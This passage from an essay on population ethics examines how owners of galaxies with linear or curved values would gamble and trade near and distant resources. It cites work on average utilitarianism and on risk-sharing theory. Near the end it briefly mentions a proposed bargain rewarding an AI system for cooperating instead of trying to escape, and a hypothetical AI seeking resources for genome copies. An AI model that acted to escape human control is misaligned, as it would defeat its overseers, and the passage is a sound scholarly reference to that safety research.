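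Blackorby and colleagues prove that, given their basic axioms and a form of separability weaker than existence independence, any view that avoids both conclusions must sometimes recommend creating people whose lives are not worth living. They keep existence independence and a positive critical level. They argue that the sadistic conclusion won't affect decisions when an available outcome has average wellbeing above the critical level, since the best option will then also have average wellbeing above that level. It would be just as reasonable to give up separability, but that wouldn't necessarily avoid similar problems. Tarsney and colleagues point out that if ten people each have a wellbeing of 10, an average utilitarian would rather add one person at −1 than two people at 1.

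The repugnant conclusion is an objection to the choice of critical level, so it counts little against linear preferences in general. The owner with α = 1 in the earlier example built a smaller, happier society than the owner with α = 0 and still had linear preferences. Attitudes to risk are a more serious problem. An owner who maximises the expected total would trade a galaxy full of flourishing people for a one-in-a-million chance of two million such galaxies, even though the trade would almost certainly leave nobody living in any of them. Two million is within Bostrom and colleagues' estimate of the number of galaxies people could reach.

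The axioms so far don't require this, because they cover only certain outcomes. Taking the square root of every total leaves the ranking of those outcomes unchanged but makes the owner more cautious about gambles. The Egyptology problem then reappears. Suppose the owner must choose between one galaxy for certain and a coin toss that yields either three galaxies or none. If no one lives anywhere else, the certain galaxy scores 1 and the toss scores 0.87, so she declines the toss. If ten other galaxies are full of people she can never meet or affect, the certain galaxy scores √11, or 3.32, and the toss scores the average of √13 and √10, or 3.38, so she accepts it. Her preferences also become more nearly linear as the number of lives elsewhere grows.

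*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) argues for additive views from choices under risk. In its opening example, Bob exists in both of two possible states, while Ann exists in only one, and the choice between two options makes no difference to her. Suppose the states are equally likely and Ann's wellbeing is 1 when she exists. The first option gives Bob 1 in the state he shares with Ann and 7 in the other. The second gives him 9 in the shared state and 1 in the other, so it is better for him. But expected average wellbeing is 4 under the first option and 3 under the second, so an average utilitarian who maximised it would choose the first. Expected total wellbeing is higher under the second option, at 5.5 compared with 4.5.

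The proof needs an axiom that society should prefer the second option in such cases. This axiom applies only to people who are certain to exist, so accepting it doesn't require comparing living with never existing. People who dislike such comparisons therefore have a harder time avoiding the additive conclusion, but limiting the axiom in this way doesn't make the million-to-one gamble any easier to accept.

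These disagreements matter in practice because additive views generally give great importance to large changes in population size, as Tarsney and Thomas observe in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. For someone with an additive view, what happens to distant galaxies could easily outweigh everything that happens on Earth.

### Would owners change their minds?

Few people today have linear preferences on a cosmic scale. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that reflection with the help of superintelligent AI might plausibly make these preferences much more common. Each person could run billions of reflections, each simulating millions of years of thought from a different starting point. AI advisers could also find arguments that no human would have thought of and point out plain mistakes in reasoning. For example, someone who likes both separability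 and a ceiling on the value of population would soon learn that the two conflict.

Learning about the conflict doesn't settle which principle to give up. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people could reflect without any factual or logical mistakes and still reach very different views, particularly if there are no objective moral truths. They think people might disagree, for example, about the exact mathematical form of any diminishing returns. The impossibility result fits this expectation, since three owners could understand the same proofs and still disagree if one can't accept the repugnant conclusion, another can't accept the sadistic conclusion and the third can't accept the relevance of Egyptians.

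MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that most people will want to act on open-ended moral reflection. They compare the choice to buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that after countless years of reflection you would no longer see why your partner's interests should come before a stranger's, and would spend the money differently, but you would probably still buy the present. They suspect that most people today would find the idea of such reflection confusing, expect their views to survive it, or see their more reflective self as an unwelcome stranger.

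Others might reflect only within limits they have set beforehand, such as a religion or a commitment to environmentalism, much as politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook. Having an adviser explain the arguments would not necessarily help either, because a conclusion that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them after an afternoon.

These doubts rest on how people behave now and on imagined cases, so they are weak evidence about owners who have centuries to think and few personal uses left for their wealth. But they suggest that separability will mainly persuade people who already want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with approximately linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist,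 then about one in a hundred people with approximately linear preferences is too. The other 99 would want more galaxies for other reasons, such as making copies of themselves.

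## Why a large universe makes curved values behave like linear ones

Altruists who reject separability can value each additional life less as the total number of lives grows. But if that total includes enough lives they can't affect, they may still value their own contribution almost linearly, because it covers only a short, nearly straight stretch of their value curve.

Suppose Leila values the universe at √G, where G is the number of galaxies full of flourishing people. In an otherwise empty universe, filling one galaxy adds 1 and filling two adds 1.41, so doubling her contribution makes it worth 1.41 times as much. If one galaxy elsewhere is already flourishing, filling one raises the value from 1 to 1.41, a gain of 0.41, and filling two raises it to 1.73, a gain of 0.73. Doubling her contribution now makes it worth 1.77 times as much. If a million galaxies elsewhere are flourishing, the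 factor is 1.9999995, almost the 2 it would be if her values were linear.

The good that exists whatever she does is the background. For a background B and a contribution x,

relative risk aversion over x = x/(B + x) × relative risk aversion over the total.

Leila's relative risk aversion over the total is ½. If she supplies a millionth of the total, her relative risk aversion over her own contribution is only half a millionth, so her preferences over that contribution are very close to linear. Even someone with a relative risk aversion of 4 over the total has a relative risk aversion of only 0.04 over their own contribution if they supply 1% of the total.

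A large background also makes Leila more willing to take gambles like the earlier coin toss for three galaxies or none. Many people adopt curved values because such gambles seem reckless, so a large universe would remove one of their main reasons for doing so.

### Average utilitarians in a crowded universe

The same thing happens to people who care about average wellbeing. Adding n lives with average wellbeing w to a background of p lives with average wellbeing c raises the overall average by

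n(w − c)/(n + p).

When n is much smaller than p, this is roughly n(w − c)/p, which is proportional to n. The table shows how much more a contribution is worth after doubling.

| Size of background relative to the original contribution | Square root of total | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1 |
| Equal | 1.77 | 1.33 |
| 10 times | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| 1 million times | 1.9999995 | 1.999998 |

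Tarsney and Thomas prove a general version. As the background population grows and its average welfare stays at c, average utilitarians come to rank any two options as someone with an additive view and a critical level of c would. They also come to agree with that person on how much better one option is than another, which matters for gambles. How large the background population must be depends on the options.

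In an example based on theirs, an average utilitarian can either raise the wellbeing of 10 billion people from 1 to 2, or leave them at 1 and create a trillion people at 1.5. If there are no other people, average wellbeing is 2 under the first option and about 1.5 under the second, and creating even more people at 1.5 would never raise the second average to 2. But if 4 billion other people have lived with a wellbeing of 0, the averages are 1.43 and 1.49, so the average utilitarian would create the trillion.

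Tarsney and Thomas prove the same result for views that multiply average wellbeing by a population factor with a ceiling. They also prove it for views that subtract a penalty for inequality, provided that the penalty varies smoothly with the distribution of wellbeing and that the whole distribution in the background population stays fixed as that population grows. The resulting additive view may give extra weight to people who are badly off.

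Only one of the views studied is an exception. A large background population makes it more extreme and never makes it additive. This view gives the worst-off person in the universe the most weight, and multiplies the weight by a fixed fraction for each step up the ranking. Suppose a great many people already have a wellbeing of 100. On this view, adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 ranks above everyone else and counts for almost nothing.

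Even where the result holds, someone with linear preferences may not want to create more people. If the background population is mostly small wild animals that die young, its average wellbeing is probably near zero, and an average utilitarian would want to fill galaxies with people much as a total utilitarian would. If the background population is mostly members of alien civilisations who are happier than anyone she could create, she would do best to leave her galaxies empty.

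A large background population brings back a version of the repugnant conclusion, which people often adopt average utilitarianism to avoid. If the background population's average welfare is zero, an average utilitarian would rather add enough people with lives barely worth living than a given number with excellent lives.

An average utilitarian could also have linear preferences without a large universe, if it is possible for a person's wellbeing to rise in proportion to their resources. Giving everything to such a person would raise average wellbeing by the same amount for each unit of resources, since the number of people would stay the same. Someone whose wellbeing was proportional to the number of happy years they lived might qualify, if extra years never required more resources than earlier ones.

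### How large the background is

Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. They assume that 10¹¹ were alive at any time and that a tenth of them died each year, both of which they consider conservative. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10²⁰. Only about 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, so the estimate depends heavily on whether animals count. Weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons would cut their figure to about 10¹³.

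Earth's past population is large compared with the number of lives a few stars could support, but tiny compared with the number a galaxy could. On Bostrom and colleagues' figures, a star can support at least 10¹⁵ lives. An average utilitarian with a background population of 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates would achieve half of the greatest possible improvement with 500,000 stars. With a galaxy of a hundred billion stars she would achieve 99.9995% of it, so a second galaxy would be nearly worthless to her.

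Tarsney and Thomas find the same pattern when they calculate the value of humanity's survival. They suppose that 10¹⁰ people are alive now with a wellbeing of 1, and that 10¹⁷ people with a wellbeing of 2 will live later unless a catastrophe with a probability of one half prevents it. The background population has an average wellbeing of 0. For a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk, an average utilitarian would have each person alive now give up 0.000000002 units of wellbeing if there were no background population. The sacrifice rises to 0.000004 units with a background of 10¹³ lives, and to 0.02 with 10²⁰, the same as on the additive view. In the middle case, making the future population ten times larger would barely change the answer.

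The curved values of someone who owns whole galaxies therefore behave like linear ones only if there is a large background population beyond Earth. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, and Tarsney and Thomas cite evidence that the universe is at least 150 times larger than that region. If civilisations arise independently in many places, about 99% or more of them should be out of reach. But nobody has found another civilisation, and Tarsney and Thomas regard the existence of others as entirely speculative. The universe could also be infinite, in which case its average wellbeing may not be well defined. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that people could then compare outcomes only within the finite part they can affect, using the corresponding additive view.

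Other people's galaxies could also provide the background. If 20 billion owners each had one galaxy and most filled it with flourishing people, Leila's share of the total would be tiny even in a universe without aliens. If they built shrines to themselves instead, there would be almost no background, and her preferences would stay curved. The same would be true if she owned every reachable galaxy and there was no life beyond them.

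Even a large number of other owners doesn't make Leila's curved values behave like linear ones if their results depend on the same event as hers. Suppose a million owners with Leila's values have one flourishing galaxy each, and each can stake it on a coin toss for 2.2 galaxies or nothing. With separate coins, the total would almost certainly rise to about 1.1 million, so they should all accept. If one coin decides for everyone, the total will be either 2.2 million or zero. The expected value of √G then falls from 1,000 to 742, so they should all refuse.

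A similar problem arises if Leila reasons much as people elsewhere do. She might neglect her galaxy because it is a small part of the universe. If everyone with her values neglected their own galaxies for the same reason, the combined loss could be large.

### A fainter preference

The other galaxies that make Leila's preferences nearly linear also make them weaker. The first galaxy she adds is worth 1 to her in an otherwise empty universe, but only 0.0005 when a million others are flourishing. Omar values every galaxy at 1, so he then cares about another galaxy 2,000 times as much as she does. If both have the same logarithmic utility for personal spending, she will spend 2,000 times as much on herself as he does on himself before she spends anything on new lives. With square-root utility, the factor is 4 million.

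A stronger linear preference, such as one for shrines, could also lead her to spend nothing on new lives. So we can use the large-universe argument to predict how she would gamble with resources she has set aside for new lives, but it gives no reason to expect her to set aside much.

People with additive views avoid this weakening. *Infinite Ethics* gives the example of a hundred thousand other planets whose civilisations also had holocausts. The Holocaust on Earth would be a tiny fraction of the universe's suffering, but it would still have destroyed millions of lives. Leila would have to say that preventing it mattered less because of the others. Someone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to adopt an additive view outright.

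### Not knowing how full the universe is

Leila doesn't know how many other galaxies are flourishing. Suppose she thinks there is a 99% chance that a million are and a 1% chance that none are. The expected value of filling one galaxy is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0105.

The expected value of two galaxies is about 0.0151, or 1.44 times that of one, so her preferences are almost as curved as if she knew the universe was empty. About 95% of the expected value of her first galaxy comes from the 1% chance that there are no others. If the possible background were larger, her galaxies would add even less value in a full universe, and the empty case would account for even more of the expected value. With a possible background of a million, her preferences would be nearly linear only if she put the chance of emptiness far below one in 2,000.

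*Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* gives an extreme case of this problem. Ava, an average utilitarian, can have one unit of wellbeing for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others. She believes that 10¹⁸ beings exist, but allows a one-in-a-billion chance that she is the only one and is imagining everybody else. If the others are real, helping them raises the average by 10⁻¹². If she is alone, helping herself raises it by 1, which has an expected value of 10⁻⁹. She therefore ought to choose the single unit for herself, even though she is almost certain that helping the others would do a million times as much good.

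Other curved views can lead to selfishness for the same reason, though often less strongly. The paper describes a case in which the population factor levels off at a billion times its value for one person, and someone should count their own interests at least 10,000 times as heavily as anyone else's.

Ignoring tiny probabilities would help Ava, but it wouldn't help an owner faced with a small probability that is still too large to ignore. In another example from the paper, someone thinks there is a 1% chance that 10²⁰ beings will ever live and a 99% chance that 10⁵⁰ or more will. A given increase in total wellbeing raises the average at least 10³⁰ times as much if the smaller figure is right, so she should act almost entirely as though it were.

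A different remedy is to divide expected total wellbeing by expected population. Suppose a fair coin decides the outcome of two options. The first gives one person a wellbeing of 10 on heads and nine people 20 each on tails. The second gives nine people 11 each on heads and one person 21 on tails. The second has the higher average either way, but the first scores 19 under this rule and the second scores 12. An average utilitarian who followed the rule would therefore choose an option certain to be worse by her own standard.

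This kind of uncertainty matters less for small holdings. Earth's past animals lived whether or not aliens exist, unless Ava's far-fetched hypothesis is true. Those animals are a large enough background for an average utilitarian who counts animals and owns one star. For someone who owns a galaxy, the argument requires near certainty that a great deal of good exists elsewhere.

### Ceilings on the value of the universe

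Bounded moral views put a ceiling on value. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* distinguishes views that limit the value of the whole universe from views that limit the difference humanity makes. It concludes that the first kind is linear for all practical purposes, because humanity can make only a tiny difference to such a large total.

That conclusion depends on how the curve approaches its ceiling. If someone values G flourishing galaxies at 1 − e^(−G), filling two galaxies is worth 1.37 times as much as filling one, however many are already flourishing. A larger background makes the owner's share of the total smaller, but relative risk aversion over the total rises at the same rate and cancels the effect. With ten galaxies in the background, each contribution is worth about 1/22,000 of what it would be in an empty universe, but the value of larger contributions levels off just as quickly.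 With the saturating formula min(G, T), further galaxies are worth nothing once the background reaches T.

Valuing variety gives a curve of this exponential kind. If there are K kinds of life worth having and kinds occur at random, m lives will include about K(1 − e^(−m/K)) of them. When the background contains far more than K lives, nearly every kind already exists somewhere, and filling another galaxy adds almost no variety. A large universe therefore doesn't make a preference for variety behave like a linear one.

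Someone might avoid this by counting only the variety nearby. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so the other branches contain vast numbers of people. An owner who cares only about variety in our branch will still see diminishing returns as settlers fill more stars with similar lives. Ignoring the other branches may be less arbitrary than caring about happiness per acre, because many people would be less upset to lose one of two identical Earths in the same galaxy than to let a quantum coin toss destroy the only Earth in half of all branches. If they are right, distance in space and separation between branches differ morally.

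If variety counts across all branches, an owner might get increasing returns. People who live together can check that they aren't repeating one another's lives, which people in separate branches can't do. A billion people in one place might therefore add more variety than a billion scattered across branches.

### Caring about less than the whole universe

The background makes no difference to Ruth, or to anyone else who cares only about their own life or community. It also doesn't matter to an altruist who cares about the difference she makes herself. If filling one galaxy would satisfy her, it will satisfy her no matter how many other galaxies are flourishing.

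Forethought accepts that views with a low limit on the difference humanity makes are not linear in practice. Its main objection is that they can favour an option even when another gives the universe a better chance of reaching every level of value. For example, suppose a fair coin decides whether the background is zero galaxies or one. The first option fills one galaxy for certain, for a total of one or two. The second fills 2.1 galaxies if the background is zero and 0.1 if it is one, for a total of 2.1 or 1.1. The second is better for the universe because it is at least as likely to reach any given total. But an altruist who takes the square root of her own contribution scores the first at 1 and the second at 0.88 on average, so she picks the first.

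That objection is serious if she claims to want whatever is best for the universe, but weaker if she simply wants to have helped.

The limit may also apply only to good things. Forethought considers a view on which one flourishing star system achieves more than half of the best possible score, and bad things are scored separately on a matching scale. On this view, a future with 10²² stars would lose more than half its achievable value if one of them were full of misery. Someone with these values would gain little from filling a second galaxy with good lives, but might give up a lot of resources to stop somebody else from filling it with miserable ones. If their concern about misery had no limit, they could have a linear preference for preventing it.

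Other altruists might count only the people their choices could affect, which excludes the past and the unreachable parts of the universe. Tarsney and Thomas reply that choices usually leave many people and animals in the affectable region as well off as before, so some background remains. They also show that two average utilitarians who count only the present and future can work against each other. In their example, A chooses between a person with a wellbeing of 0 who lives now and one with a wellbeing of −1 who lives later. B then adds either three people at 5 or one at 6, also living later.

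If A picks the person at 0, that person will be gone when B chooses, so B will add the single person at 6. The average over everyone A counts is then 3. If A picks the person at −1, B will add the three people at 5 to keep the average up, and A's average will be 3.5. A therefore picks the person at −1, even though both A and B would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

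## A model of trade between safe nearby resources and risky distant ones

People with linear preferences could come to control most spending without persuading anyone, by acquiring most resources through trade. Forethought expects them to give up their safe holdings near Earth in exchange for most of the claims on distant resources held by people with sublinear preferences. A small model shows how much the two groups would trade.

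### A worked example

Suppose there is 1 unit of near resources, say one galaxy. There are also 99 units of far resources, unless aliens already occupy them, in which case there are none available. Everyone thinks the two cases are equally likely. A linear group and a sublinear group each own half a near unit and a claim to 49.5 far units. They can trade before anyone knows which case is true.

The linear group cares only about the expected amount of resources. A near unit is certain to be available and a far unit has an even chance of being available, so the group would trade its half near unit for anything more than one far unit. The sublinear group would give up many more far units for that half unit. It has only half a unit if the far resources are occupied and 50 units if they are free, so another half unit matters much more to it in the occupied case.

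In equilibrium, the sublinear group buys the whole near unit. Let c be the total it then holds if the far resources are free, and let p be the number of units in the free case that trade for one unit in the occupied case. With relative risk aversion γ, the marginal utility of x is x^(−γ). The price settles where the sublinear group wants exactly the one unit that exists in the occupied case, which gives the marginal condition

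p = 1^(−γ) / c^(−γ) = c^γ.

The group starts with 50 units in the free case and spends some of them on the extra half unit in the occupied case, so its budget condition is

c = 50 − p/2.

Together these give c + ½c^γ = 50. If γ is 1, c is 33.3. If γ is 2, c is √101 − 1, or about 9.0.

The groups can get the same result by swapping ownership of near and far resources, without a contract that pays out differently in the two cases. If γ is 2, the linear group trades its half of the near unit for 41.5 far units, leaving the sublinear group with the whole near unit and about 8 far units. The last column of the table shows the outcome if the linear group starts with 5% of everything instead of half.

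| Relative risk aversion of the sublinear group | Far units it pays for half a near unit | Its share if the far resources are free | Its share if free, when linear owners start with 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 3.9 | 46.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 17.2 | 33.3% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 41.5 | 9.0% | 34.7% |
| 4 | 47.4 | 3.1% | 6.5% |

If the far resources are occupied, the sublinear group owns everything in every row.

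The trade leaves both groups better off by their own standards. With γ at 2, the sublinear group's original holdings were worth as much to it as a guaranteed 0.99 units, and its holdings after the trade are worth as much as a guaranteed 1.80 units. The linear group's expected holdings rise from 25.25 units to 45.5.

### Efficient risk sharing

Economists worked out the theory behind this trade for insurance companies that pass parts of their risks to one another. *A Theory of Insurance Premiums* (Borch 1985) gives the conditions for a Pareto optimal arrangement, in which no company can do better without making another worse off. In each outcome, k_r·u_r′(y_r) must be the same for every company, where y_r is what company r ends up with, u_r′ is its marginal utility, and k_r is a positive constant. Otherwise two companies would place different relative values on units in different outcomes,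 and both could gain by trading. The companies' budgets determine the constants.

Borch also gives a rule for who should bear the risk. A participant's risk tolerance is the inverse of their absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, and in a Pareto optimum the market's risk tolerance is the sum of the participants' tolerances. Participants with linear preferences have infinite risk tolerance, so Borch concludes that they should carry all the risk.

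The linear group in the example can't fully protect the sublinear group against the far resources being occupied, even though it gives up everything it has in that case. At prices that matched the probabilities, the sublinear group would choose 25.25 units whether or not the far resources were occupied, but only one unit exists if they are. If there were many possible totals instead of two, the sublinear group would own everything up to some fixed amount and the linear group would own everything above it. The sublinear group would be like a company's bondholders, who have first claim on its assets, and the linear group would be like its shareholders, who own whatever remains.

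The trade also requires the groups' utility functions to differ in curvature. If both groups had a relative risk aversion of 2, each would value a unit in the occupied case at 10,000 units in the free case, so neither would have a reason to sell. Each would keep half of everything, even though both would have steeply sublinear preferences.

Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, defines a syndicate as a group that makes a joint decision under uncertainty and shares the payoff. Its members may differ in both their risk tolerance and their probability estimates. Settling distant galaxies would involve a joint decision, because somebody has to use matter near Earth to build and fuel the probes. A linear group that had sold all its near resources would own 91 units of a free universe but could not reach them. It would have to keep some near resources or persuade the new owners to sell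 it what it needed.

### How steep the curvature has to be

If γ is above 1, the value for logarithmic utility, the sublinear group's share of the universe shrinks towards zero as the number of far galaxies grows. Suppose there is one near galaxy and 20 billion far ones, roughly the number that humanity could in principle reach. If γ is 2, the group keeps about 141,000 galaxies when the far ones are free, which is less than a thousandth of one per cent. If γ is 4, it keeps 376. But if γ is 1, it keeps a third of the universe, however many far galaxies there are. If γ is ½, it keeps almost half, because the near galaxy is too small to be worth a noticeable part of its distant claims.

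So sublinear owners will trade away most of their resources only if their relative risk aversion is above 1. Owners with logarithmic utility, whose relative risk aversion is exactly 1, give up only a third of their claims if they start with half of everything. People who split their budgets in fixed fractions between private and shared spending also have a relative risk aversion of 1, because their utility is a sum of logarithms whose weights add up to 1. Forethought thinks this fixed-fraction pattern matches how people behave today, which is a serious problem for the ownership argument. Hall and Jones' value of 2 would support the argument, but it may not hold for someone deciding between one galaxy and a thousand.

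Even with steep curvature, the linear group dominates only if its gamble succeeds. With γ at 2, it holds 90% of the expected resources, and that figure is a reasonable one to use when estimating how much good or harm the future will contain. But it is a poor guide to whose preferences will decide how humanity uses its resources, because there is a 50% chance that linear owners hold 91% of them and a 50% chance that they hold nothing.

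The result also varies by place. Under the ownership swap, the sublinear group owns the whole near galaxy even when the far ones are free. Real linear owners need food and somewhere to live, so they would presumably keep a little of it. Still, visitors near Earth might see almost no sign of linear preferences while linear owners were filling billions of distant galaxies with whatever they wanted.

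### Who sets the price

The figures in the table assume that many owners in each group compete with one another and take the price as given. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, found that price-taking doesn't in general lead to a Pareto optimum in his model. Participants would have to negotiate, and he suggested treating the problem as a cooperative game. His 1985 paper reaches a competitive equilibrium by assuming a complete market, in which every possible portfolio has a price.

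Negotiation could greatly change the outcome of the near-far swap. With γ at 2, if the linear group could dictate terms, it would leave the sublinear group with just over 0.99 units in either case and keep 99% of a free universe. If the sublinear group could dictate terms, it would get the whole near unit and still keep 49.5% of a free universe. Both outcomes are Pareto optimal, and the competitive price gives an outcome between them.

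Competition matters even more when linear owners are rare. In the last column of the table, linear owners who begin with 5% end up with 65% of a free universe when γ is 2, because the sublinear owners bid against each other for the last 5% of the near resources and together give up 60 far units for it. A government buying on behalf of all the sublinear owners could get the same near resources for slightly more than 0.1 far units, and the linear share would stay close to 5%. Whether a small linear minority ends up owning most resources therefore depends on whether the sublinear owners compete or buy together.

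### The chance that the far resources are occupied

The swap requires a real chance that distant resources will be unavailable. With γ at 2, the sublinear group keeps 9% of an unoccupied universe if the chance of occupation is 50%, 22% if it is 10%, and 41% if it is 1%. The chance matters less at a higher γ. With γ at 4, the group keeps only 9% even when the chance is 1%.

These probabilities are the sublinear group's own estimates. Within broad limits, the linear group's estimates don't affect the price, because that group sells all its near resources anyway. A risk-averse group that was confident no aliens existed would therefore keep most of its distant claims. Such confidence might be hard to dispute, since nobody has found another civilisation. But other dangers could have the same effect as aliens, such as a chance that no probe can survive the journey.

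The far resources must also share the same risk. If each of the 99 far units had its own coin toss, the sublinear group could keep its half of each, expect about 25 units with little variation, and have little reason to trade them for safe nearby ones. *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society* (Aase, 2022) describes the mutuality principle as a main message of risk-sharing theory. Under this principle, each person's final holding depends only on the group's total, so risks that average out across the total have little effect on anyone's holding.

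The risk to galaxies probably lies between these extremes. An expanding civilisation would tend to occupy neighbouring galaxies together. Uncertainty about how often life begins is also shared across galaxies, so learning that one was occupied would raise the odds that others were too. But some regions could be free while others were occupied, so a sublinear owner could reduce the risk by holding claims in many directions.

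The groups have to trade before they know whether the far resources are free. Once everyone learned that they were, the sublinear group would have 50 units and no reason to trade. Very good astronomy could therefore prevent trade by revealing this too early. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that even an extremely advanced society might be unable to tell for sure whether aliens had settled a distant galaxy. Light from a galaxy a billion light-years away left it a billion years ago, so it wouldn't show whether aliens had settled there since.

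Two other differences between people could lead to much the same swap even if there were no aliens. Forethought notes that some groups might value our solar system for its own sake, while others might not care about location. Some might also want resources soon, to benefit people alive now, while others might not mind waiting. An owner who cared about neither location nor delay would be a natural buyer of distant galaxies, whatever the shape of their preferences.

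### Whether the claims would hold

People can't trade distant resources for nearby ones until they have distant claims to sell, and nobody yet has a recognised title to another galaxy. If future governments divide the galaxies among their citizens in advance, a market could follow. If galaxies go to whoever reaches them first, linear owners will send more probes instead of buying claims. Sublinear owners who stay at home would then lose the distant resources without getting any nearby ones in return.

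The discussion of *All About Concave and Convex Agents* includes a proposal for bets on the size of the universe, in which one party takes a bigger share of large universes and gives up its share of small ones. The essay itself gives an example with two friends who will both receive 10 gold pieces or both receive 40, with equal chances. Amicus values each further piece less than the last, while Vespasian values each further piece more. They agree that Vespasian will pay Amicus if they receive 10 pieces each, and that Amicus will pay Vespasian the same amount if they receive 40. If Amicus's utility is √x, Vespasian's is x² and the payment is 5 pieces, Amicus's expected utility rises from 4.74 to 4.89 and Vespasian's from 850 to 1,025.

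The friends keep their pact because they are honourable. A commenter on the essay points out that in a similar bet, the losing side has no ordinary reason to honour the bet once the coin has landed. Swapping ownership at the start avoids part of this problem, because neither side owes the other anything later. Ownership would still need protection. If the far resources turned out to be occupied, the linear owners would have nothing while their neighbours owned everything within reach, so the linear owners would have a strong reason to take some of it back.

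Forethought expects that superintelligence could make ironclad contracts possible. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon is less confident about a related bargain, in which humans reward an AI system for cooperating instead of trying to escape. The humans might break their promise, or their society might be too unstable to deliver the reward. Salamon thinks smaller promises that people can keep quickly are more trustworthy.

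In the near-far swap, the sublinear owners receive their nearby resources immediately, while the linear owners have to rely on property law lasting until their probes arrive, perhaps millions of years later. The linear owners may accept that risk. With γ at 2, they receive 41.5 far units for half a near one, so the trade would be worth making even if there were only a 3% chance that anyone would respect the new title. The sublinear owners are the ones who need reliable courts, since they have given up most of their possible distant resources for security near home.

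### Owners with no reason to sell

Ruth's preferences are more sublinear than any in the table, but she might never take part in the swap. If she has no use for more than 0.3 units, her half unit of nearby resources already satisfies her, and no offer of more would persuade her to give up her claim on the far galaxies. She would then end up with half of a free universe and use almost none of it.

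The height of the ceiling matters surprisingly much. Suppose everyone in the sublinear group has the saturating utility function min(x, T), where x and T refer to the group as a whole. If T is 0.8, the group needs another 0.3 near units. The linear group has more than that to sell, so competition among its members keeps the price down to about 0.6 far units per near unit. The sublinear group is then fully satisfied in both cases and still owns 49.7% of a free universe. If T is 2, there aren't enough near resources to satisfy the group, so its members offer every far unit they have no use for in exchange for near ones, and they keep only 2%. Sublinear owners therefore sell most of their claims when there isn't quite enough near Earth to satisfy them all, but if one star is more than Ruth can use, a galaxy would be more than enough for everyone like her.

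In the model, people can offer Ruth only resources, but in reality a linear buyer could still get her unwanted galaxy by doing her a favour or just asking for it. If she left the galaxy idle, it would add nothing to linear spending. Forethought mentions that people might jointly choose to keep large parts of space as nature preserves.

Ruth might also keep her claim in case she changes her mind. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that she will later want galaxies for their own sake, and weights that preference accordingly. Her current utility function is then something like min(x, T) + 0.1x, so she would sell what she holds above T only for a price that a linear owner would accept. Few people will be certain what they will want in a million years, so this could be a common reason not to sell.

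Status and security give owners a reason to care about their share of the total rather than the amount they own. A group might be comfortable with 9 galaxies but still fear what neighbours with 91 could do to it. If the sublinear group in the example had a relative risk aversion of 2 over its share of the total, it would keep 41% of a free universe instead of 9%. It would hold on to its distant claims for protection, because having little in a rich universe would worry it more than having little in a small one.

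### If ours is the small universe

So far, linear owners have given up one galaxy for a chance at many. They might give up all the reachable galaxies for the same reason. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that new physics will open up a trillion times the resources we know about. The known galaxies now take the place of the nearby resources. If a linear group and a group with γ = 2 own equal shares and trade before anyone learns whether the new resources are available, the linear group sells every known galaxy and nearly doubles its claim on the new resources. There is then a 99.9% chance that the new resources are unavailable and the linear group controls no resources.

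Wei Dai has raised this possibility for total utilitarians. The 2018 essay *Beyond Astronomical Waste* restates the argument that a total utilitarian should have made a deal to trade away influence in our universe for influence in universes with much greater resources, so it might be rational to act as if that deal had been made. Total utilitarians would then leave the galaxies within our reach to others. The essay adds that a total utilitarian may not accept this argument.

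The obvious reason is that nobody made the deal. In the near-far swap, Omar gives up a near galaxy because he has received something for it. Here he would be honouring a hypothetical deal, with people who never promised him anything, after learning that he had lost. Some decision theorists think a person should follow whatever policy they would have chosen before learning the facts, and on that view he may have to honour the deal anyway. Most people would probably find this hard to believe, and no one has worked out in detail how such theories apply to human beings.

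The problem is more awkward for someone who is unsure which moral view is right. One proposal is that they should imagine a parliament, with delegates for each view in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and do what the delegates agree on. When physicists still thought the universe might support unlimited computation, the total utilitarian delegates would have traded away their votes in any finite universe. Most cosmologists now expect that only a finite amount of computation will be possible, so the person should have stopped caring about distant galaxies, although people who hold these views generally haven't. The person could forbid the delegates to trade, but would then sometimes choose one option when every moral view they took seriously preferred another.

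A linear owner who takes very large universes seriously may still not want to gamble with ordinary resources. Salamon describes an AI system that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If the maximum is low, the system prefers a trillionth of the universe for certain to a 10% chance of all of it. If the maximum is about as many as the universe can hold, it prefers the gamble. If the maximum is far higher still, the system cares mostly about remote possibilities, such as a one in 10²⁰ chance that strange physics would allow 10²⁰⁰ copies. It then needs to be able to do physics experiments, and that ability doesn't grow in proportion to the resources it controls, so it may be quite averse to risking what it has.

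A comment on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* suggests that a few galaxies might be enough for all the useful research such an owner could do. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* proposes using some fraction of our universe's resources to search for larger universes that we might be able to influence, including any in which our own is a simulation. Owners with these aims would have linear preferences over everything that might exist but steeply sublinear preferences over the galaxies they could buy. Like the cautious owners, they would swap distant resources for near ones, so the two groups would compete for the safe resources near Earth.

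## Models of who owns the wealth after long investment

The near-far swap happens once, but owners decide every year how much to spend and invest, and what risks to take. Small differences in these decisions compound, and over a thousand years they could move most wealth towards or away from linear owners without anyone making a large trade.

### Who gets the growth

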